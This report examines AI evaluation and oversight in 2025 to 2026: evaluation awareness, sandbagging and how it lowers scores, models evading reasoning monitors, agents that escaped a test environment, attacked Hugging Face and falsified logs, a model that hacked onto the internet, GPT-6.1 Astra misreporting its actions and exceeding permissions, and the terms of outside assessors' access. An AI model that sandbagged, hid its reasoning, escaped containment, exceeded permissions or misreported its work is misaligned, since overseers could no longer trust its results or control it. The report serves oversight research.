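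The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Breaking a scheme with *n* bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps, so cutting 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce the number of steps by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no real system. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The discovery was useful because it came before anyone depended on HAWK, but the same ability would be dangerous if someone secretly used it against a scheme that banks or governments already rely on.

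Anthropic's pre-release tests gave a partial warning. In April the company had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later confirmed a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but found that its practical gain in discovering them was unclear. Those findings concerned mistakes in programs, whereas the HAWK attack exposed a weakness in the scheme's mathematics. No published test from before April appears to have predicted the attack.

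The usual hacking tests would probably not have done so. The sets that OpenAI used for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 include cryptography puzzles, but whoever writes a puzzle puts a weakness in it for someone to find. A researcher studying a real scheme does not know whether it has one, so a model could solve every puzzle without showing whether it can do original work.

Research-level mathematics and cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, are not among OpenAI's tracked categories, Google's capability levels or the four risks in the EU Code. The cybersecurity categories would cover some of the consequences of these capabilities. A model that broke a widely used cryptographic scheme could help an attacker get into many well-defended systems, which is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. But that definition concerns attacks on working systems, so it gives testers no particular reason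 to check whether a model can break a scheme that nobody uses yet. Anthropic can use its Risk Reports to discuss dangers that have no threshold, but it is not required to.

The gap matters more as models get better at mathematics. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz says it was made via Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof does not break any encryption, but models that can do such work may also find weaknesses that experts have missed.

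Developers could test for this directly by giving a new model schemes whose weaknesses researchers discovered only after its training data ended, and seeing whether it finds them. With the designers' agreement, they could also test the model on schemes still under review. If each attempt cost as much as the one on HAWK, a developer could not repeat it for every snapshot, but could easily afford a few before a major release.

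## Testing stronger reasoning, 2025 to 2026

A low score on a capability test shows a lack of ability only if the model performed as well as it could. In 2024 Apollo Research found that o1 sometimes behaved differently when it believed it was being tested. Models have since become much better at reasoning, including about the tests themselves.

### When a model recognises a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Better reasoning makes this more likely, because the model notices details that don't fit and works out why. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the usual giveaways: inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. OpenAI also uses a broader term, metagaming, for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task, such as how a grader will score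 the answer.

A model that recognises a test may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 risk report, in which the company says its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand its monitoring better, than its researchers believe. The company gives two broad reasons why a model might sandbag. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, so a test of deception would underestimate its ability to deceive. It might also have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of release or reducing the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct it to do badly.

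Recent models show more evaluation awareness than earlier ones. Apollo saw signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI reported more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Google found much more in Gemini 4 Argon than in its earlier models, though Mowshowitz, reviewing Google's report, found mixed evidence on whether this affected the results. He also quotes Argon deciding not to hijack a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason for it would not apply if the model thought nobody was watching.

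Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' results on a safety test called Respect Warnings with their behaviour at similar moments in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

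The gap seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook a genuine warning for a trick it was supposed to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, but it was a poor guide to how often any one of them would ignore a warning in real use.

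### How sandbagging can hide a capability

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can do at least 40 of 100 test tasks. A new model can do 60, but it recognises 50 of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails them. It passes 60% of the other 50, which gives it a score of 30. The developer concludes that the model is 10 points below the threshold, when its true ability is 20 points above it.

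If a model can do a share *c* of the tasks and deliberately fails the share *r* that it recognises, it will score *c* × (1 − *r*), provided the tasks it recognises are as difficult as the rest. The model in the example would score below 40% if it recognised slightly more than a third of the tasks.

A developer who knew *r* could calculate the true score, since 30% ÷ (1 − 0.5) is 60%. But the developer knows only how often the model mentions its suspicions that it is being tested. If it mentions them in 20 of the 50 tasks it recognises and the developer leaves those 20 out, the score becomes 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, which is closer to the true score but still below the threshold. Apollo's 41.1% is likewise probably a minimum for how often Astra recognised tests, and it does not measure how often the model acted on that recognition.

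### Making tests more realistic

An obvious remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's Codex tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

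A model can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools reply inconsistently. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving their tests. They also can't easily tell whether a model has recognised a test, because a model that does so without mentioning it looks much like one that has been fooled.

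Two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its assigned task gave opposite impressions:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trap: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| UK institute's simulation: completed an attack through a software supplier | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the first result as a sign of better alignment. The company took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and placed an extra prize in the surrounding test system, where the model was not supposed to look. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this setup is contrived and easy to recognise, and that in at least half of the cases Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Astra may have learned restraint, recognised the trap, or done both.

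The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, ran the second test with simulated tools and no access to real systems. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra often identified the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. It did this far less often when the institute told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. The model may have detected that the test was simulated and treated the attack as harmless. Even so, the result is a good reason not to generalise from OpenAI's 0%.

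### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this works only if the model writes down what matters. To test how much control models had over what a monitor would read, OpenAI asked them to change how they reasoned in a set of more than 13,000 tasks. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (fragments of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, it sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks included no visible reasoning.

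OpenAI also pushed Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could sandbag without being caught. "If the model were to try to sandbag covertly ..." the company wrote in the system card, as quoted by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI replies that the findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it has seen no sign of secret messages in the reasoning. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring.

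According to Mowshowitz's account of Google's report, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat the monitors when it has a reason to, but it then does worse on hard problems because it needs the written reasoning steps. OpenAI similarly thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about complicated sabotage, but not about sandbagging, because reasoning less doesn't stop a model from deliberately underperforming.

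Developers try to keep a model's written reasoning honest by not training on it. If training penalised suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out rather than stop having them. Google avoids training directly against its monitors, and OpenAI recommends that automatic graders not see the reasoning. Both also monitor actions, and OpenAI has detectors for the model's internal activity. Forkast reports that Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from their actions alone. But deliberate failure on a test may look the same as real failure, so monitoring actions may not reveal it.

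### Training models not to scheme

Developers can also try to train a model not to scheme. With Apollo, OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions then fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. It defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

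OpenAI acknowledged that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, so some of the thirtyfold reduction could have come from models behaving well because they knew they were being observed. Even in the tests, rare but serious failures remained.

OpenAI now also uses AI auditors, which are agents with a large computing budget that search for misbehaviour by other models. They have found models that used someone else's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and made up records without telling the user. These findings are easier to trust than a good score because staff can inspect each one.

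### The Hugging Face incident

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both as versions without guardrails, which a test of maximum capability calls for. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. It intended to keep the agents in a sealed environment and isolated from one another.

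Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were accidentally impossible, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. The agents looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and within hours they could produce the correct flags. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had apparently not built in that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

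METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the group. Others studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

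Kumari notes that OpenAI's disclosure did not explicitly conclude that the models knew they were being tested. METR's account leaves little doubt that the agents expected a scorer to judge them and reasoned about it at length. This metagaming seems to have led the agents to attack another company, so its effects went beyond a distorted score.

METR's counts are more reliable than its account of motives. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data lacked some communication by the agents under investigation, and the inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training.

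Testers had wrongly assumed that a test inside a sealed environment could not harm anyone outside it. They relied on this assumption when they removed a model's safeguards and gave it tools and plenty of time. These steps help to show what a model can do, but they also make an escape more dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers. The incident also spoiled the measurement, because testers cannot tell what one agent can do alone when agents share their work.

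OpenAI had already had a warning when an earlier internal model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew the model and later restored it for staff with better safeguards, but Transformer notes that the company apparently waited at least ten weeks to disclose the incident.

### Pauses and safety cases at OpenAI

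OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then restored them one by one. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Monitoring now used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff could not tell within another 30 minutes whether it was a false alarm, they were to pause the work.

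Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's risk report, where the company says its models may understand how they are monitored better than its researchers think.

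OpenAI's new procedures soon failed to stop a training run promptly. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that it reached an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

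The company responded with a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This fixes the mechanical fault, but a person or an automatic monitor still has to decide to stop the run.

OpenAI also began to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of deployment and traces them to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new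 level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists some of the suggested contents, including records that agents cannot alter and limits on how often a model may recognise tests before training must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case.

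Writing the argument down in advance helps reviewers see what evidence is missing, but a safety case that relies on a behavioural test is only as strong as that test. The limit on how often a model recognises tests could backfire, because developers who keep retraining the model to meet it may only teach the model to stop saying that it suspects a test.

### Reviews at each stage, and the model that failed

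In November OpenAI described three stages in a model's development. During research, the company trains and tests the model in a sealed environment. Staff then use it for practical work, and later people outside the company can use it. The model must pass a safety review before entering the next stage. In the first stage, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment. Alignment matters more once staff start using the model, because it can then reach the wider internet and the company's messages, code and internal systems.

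OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September after internal alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some of these tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it was allowed to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company planned to find the cause and keep using the same base model for later versions.

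The developer withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests of its tendencies, not its abilities. This was an important change, since none of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 had led a developer to withhold a model.

### Why first use inside the company matters

In November GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the level of a strong mid-career engineer. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's description of five tests. In these the model had to:

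- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed
- write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip
- reduce the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget
- compete against reference solutions in machine-learning contests

Mowshowitz thinks these tests are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company, but not by themselves. The tasks all have set goals, so they provide little evidence of whether the model can choose a research question worth pursuing.

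An outsider planning a biological attack can use a model only after it is released or stolen. The danger from self-improvement starts earlier, when the developer's own researchers begin to use the model. OpenAI's card describes how such a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give misleading accounts of experiments. This could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but it could weaken the research and safety measures for later models. A model could also obtain credentials or copies of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run without permission.

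By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer. If a model has spent months helping to build its successor, a review just before public release comes too late to prevent any harm it did during that time. OpenAI's 2025 framework is badly suited to this problem because it requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. In practice, OpenAI has gone beyond the framework since GPT-6 Astra by requiring models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them.

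The law does not yet require as much. California makes large developers describe how they manage the risks of internal use and report on them to the state, but it sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. The Hugging Face agents caused harm before any review for release, so developers need reliable containment before they run even the tests that decide whether staff can use a model.

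### Whether testing can keep up

Realistic testing is useful despite its problems. OpenAI's test of warnings ranked models usefully, even though the models often recognised it as a test. Alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and the auditors found faults that staff could confirm. Developers also have a growing amount of real work to base new tests on.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had proved hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind these opinions, but the employees have seen models that no outside critic has used. OpenAI has also written that the industry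 has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

A model that does something dangerous in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. So when GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions, OpenAI had good reason to hold it back, even if the test was not perfectly realistic. A good result is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because an unsafe model that recognised the test could produce the same result. More realistic tests can therefore keep finding faults without ever giving enough assurance to release a model that could do great damage.

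That assurance has to come partly from protections that still work if the model knows it is being watched, such as containment, access limits and monitoring after release. Anthropic says it intends to maintain arguments of this kind alongside its behavioural tests. But the September incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's containment, and OpenAI's monitors can read less of its newer models' reasoning. For the strongest models of late 2026, the employees' pessimism is therefore better supported than the hope that realistic tests will be enough. That pessimism is a clearer reason to wait for better safeguards than to never release such models.

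Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and its staff could still use such a model to write the code and tests for the next one.

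## Outside testers and the terms of their access, 2025 to 2026

Outside testers may think of abilities that a developer's staff have missed, but to find them they need a suitable version of the model, enough time, and permission to look beyond the developer's list of concerns. By late 2026 the leading developers all accepted some form of outside testing, and the argument was about who set its terms.

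### Three forms of outside assessment

In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI described three forms of outside assessment, which leave different choices to the outsiders.

| Form | What the outsiders choose | What OpenAI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Their methods and tests | The area of capability or risk, and the version of the model |
| Methodology review | Which weaknesses to point out | The question, the experiments and the evidence |
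| Subject-matter expert probing | Tasks from their own field | The fields, and the survey they fill in |

For GPT-5, independent evaluators tested long-range autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI gave them early snapshots of the model, and those testing biology and cybersecurity got versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, which Apollo Research had not been able to do with o1. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results to show where the model had improved. These results help outsiders use their time well, but they also direct attention to improvements OpenAI has already noticed.

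Expert probing is more likely to turn up something unexpected within a field, because a biologist can bring a problem that nobody at the company has considered. But OpenAI's panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 worked on biology, so they would probably have missed a large improvement in, say, planning fraud. In all three forms, the outsiders start from a field or question that someone at OpenAI chose.

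### Reviewing the tests of an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The company can't filter the requests people send to their own copies or take the copies back.

Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and checked whether it reached the High threshold in either. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the computing power and skills to do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work themselves.

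A hypothetical example shows why this made sense. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, and OpenAI's retrained model scores 50. An outside laboratory with a tenth of the computing power repeats the exercise and gets 40. That lower score may only reflect a weaker attempt, not a safer model. A reviewer who reads OpenAI's records might notice that the model had no access to a program any real attacker would use. If OpenAI adds the program and the score rises to 58, it has learned far more from the reviewer than it could from the outside laboratory.

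METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI says the reviewers' feedback changed the final retraining process, and that it recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected others. But METR describes the scope as "intentionally narrow", with OpenAI's guidelines determining which recommendations counted. Method review works well when the question is clear and the experiment is too expensive to repeat, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the developer has asked the wrong question.

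Reviewers can still reach conclusions the developer would not welcome. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had seen non-public material and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. In its review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

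### What the contracts protect and what they could suppress

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors alongside its 2025 post.

| Term | What it protects | What it could suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors keep non-public information confidential | Trade secrets, security details and dangerous technical knowledge | Findings about models that the public never gets to use |
| OpenAI reviews and approves publications | Confidentiality and factual accuracy | An unwelcome finding, or the plainest wording of it |
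| Payment never depends on the result | Assessors who report bad news | Nothing directly, though an assessor may still worry about losing future work |

The term that matters most for new capabilities is the definition of confidential information, which includes the output of any non-public model and whatever an assessor discovers by using one. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the assessor wants to publish. A finding serious enough to stop a release would therefore stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed otherwise. The definition also covers snapshots, so an assessor who tested an early snapshot might need permission to describe it even after the final model is released.

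In one contract excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. By then the finding would be out of date, since developers now replace their models every few months. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential too, which could prevent an assessor from explaining the limits on its work.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but the communications role is harder to justify because communications staff normally protect a company's reputation.

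The one detailed account of what OpenAI removed is fairly reassuring. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts to METR's GPT-5 report: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight. Still, the published reports cannot show how often approval changes a conclusion, because a report that OpenAI refused to approve would not be available for comparison.

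The payment rule removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, and some assessors decline payment altogether. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its work. An assessor that needs a company's permission to work has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even without payment.

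### Testing by governments

Government testers have less reason to worry about losing a developer's future business. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The two institutes tested o1 together in 2024. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI evaluates its models in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other areas that affect national security. OpenAI has also worked with the institutes on attacks against its biology safeguards. Such agencies could in principle use secret information to test for nuclear risks. OpenAI stopped tracking those risks partly because it could not use such information itself.

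In July 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system worked. The team later attacked the released product and found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent itself. Under certain conditions, the combined attack let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI reported them.

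The team needed experts in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, because a specialist in only one might have dismissed the flaws or never found them. CAISI found the attack in a product that customers were already using, which also shows a limit of early access.

By autumn 2026 the US government had a voluntary process for access to models before release. The Indian Express quotes Google as saying that it was taking part while gradually releasing Gemini 4 Argon, starting with vetted cybersecurity specialists. The newspaper suggests that Google wanted to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's with the US government over the Mythos models. Developers may therefore feel some pressure to take part, but they can still decline, or presumably offer less access than the testers want.

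### Assessors inside the companies

Most outside testers work from their own offices on a model that a developer gives them access to, while an embedded assessor works at the company and can see its internal records. METR tried part of the embedded approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular model. The assessment used each company's most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was due, so it can cover models that only staff use. But METR could disclose only the non-public details that the companies approved.

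On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step in his plan. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Negotiating the details was harder. According to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought extensive control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets.

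Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR does not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because METR also works for rivals, but says it will usually try to share them where the assessment really needs them.

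OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Subject | Who sets the scope | Particular limits on publication | Freedom to look elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR, apart from the closed categories | Narrow redactions, no veto | Broad |
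| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed with OpenAI, but METR sets priorities within the run | OpenAI's general terms | Within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed with OpenAI | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Within four areas |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Agreed with OpenAI, which rules on requests for more access | No public results on internal-only models | Only with OpenAI's approval |
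| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI's general terms | Unclear |

METR's kind of access at Anthropic implies broad freedom, and Anthropic has not announced a narrower remit. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and it needs approval to publish.

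According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Outside testers had far less time with o1. Apollo can explain publicly how the conditions of its access limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove evidence merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the most fully documented terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and will take no payment. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted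 report.

If Transluce discovers that an internal-only model has an alarming new ability, the committee can act on it, but the public will learn nothing unless OpenAI chooses to tell them or releases the model.

None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to look for new scientific abilities. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulation, but this concerns the model's tendencies rather than its ability to persuade. The assessors' subjects are reasonable after a summer in which agents misbehaved, but they leave the search for unlisted capabilities to OpenAI.

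### The objections to OpenAI's terms

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but wrote that their access was nothing like an employee's and fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreed scope was smaller, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Mowshowitz also pointed out that nobody would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though he considers such checks an evaluator's main job. He thought Goodfire's work closely resembled contract work for OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

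Limits on talking to staff may hide unexpected capabilities more than any other limit on outside testers' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. At OpenAI, assessors can speak freely only with staff the company has approved in advance, and they cannot read its internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The first sign of a new ability may be an engineer's remark that the model solved something it should not have been able to solve, which an assessor who sees only test results could easily miss.

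OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its contracts allow for deeper relationships. METR may conduct a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, and Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. The pilots may well become a proper programme, but OpenAI's critics have reason to judge them by what Altman promised.

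Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent inquiry would not let the company decide so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are public. Its argument also applies to Anthropic, which chose its own evaluators, though METR has much more freedom there once it has access.

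### Access without evidence the public can check

A separate METR assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how much a company can still withhold after granting extensive access. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

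Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

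His argument is stronger for methods than for measurements, because a description of the methods that speed up research could help a competitor much more than a figure for the speed-up. Readers cannot judge which kind of information Anthropic mostly removed. They have to trust METR, which itself says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Who should set the scope

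Developers have good reasons for wanting a say in what outsiders test. Their staff know the model best, so they can direct a small team to the areas where problems are most likely. In-house tests can also run throughout training, when there is still time to correct a fault, as Business Standard notes. An outside team without the developer's guidance might spend weeks on an area where the model had hardly changed.

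Security is also a serious concern. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. An assessor with secrets from several developers would be a more valuable target.

But security concerns justify controlling where information goes more than they justify limiting which questions assessors may ask. Assessors can work on company computers in a company office, and Anthropic's arrangement also keeps the embedded team's work from other METR researchers. Such protections greatly reduce the added risk of letting an assessor investigate another subject. Assessors can likewise report that a model provided dangerous biological details without including those details.

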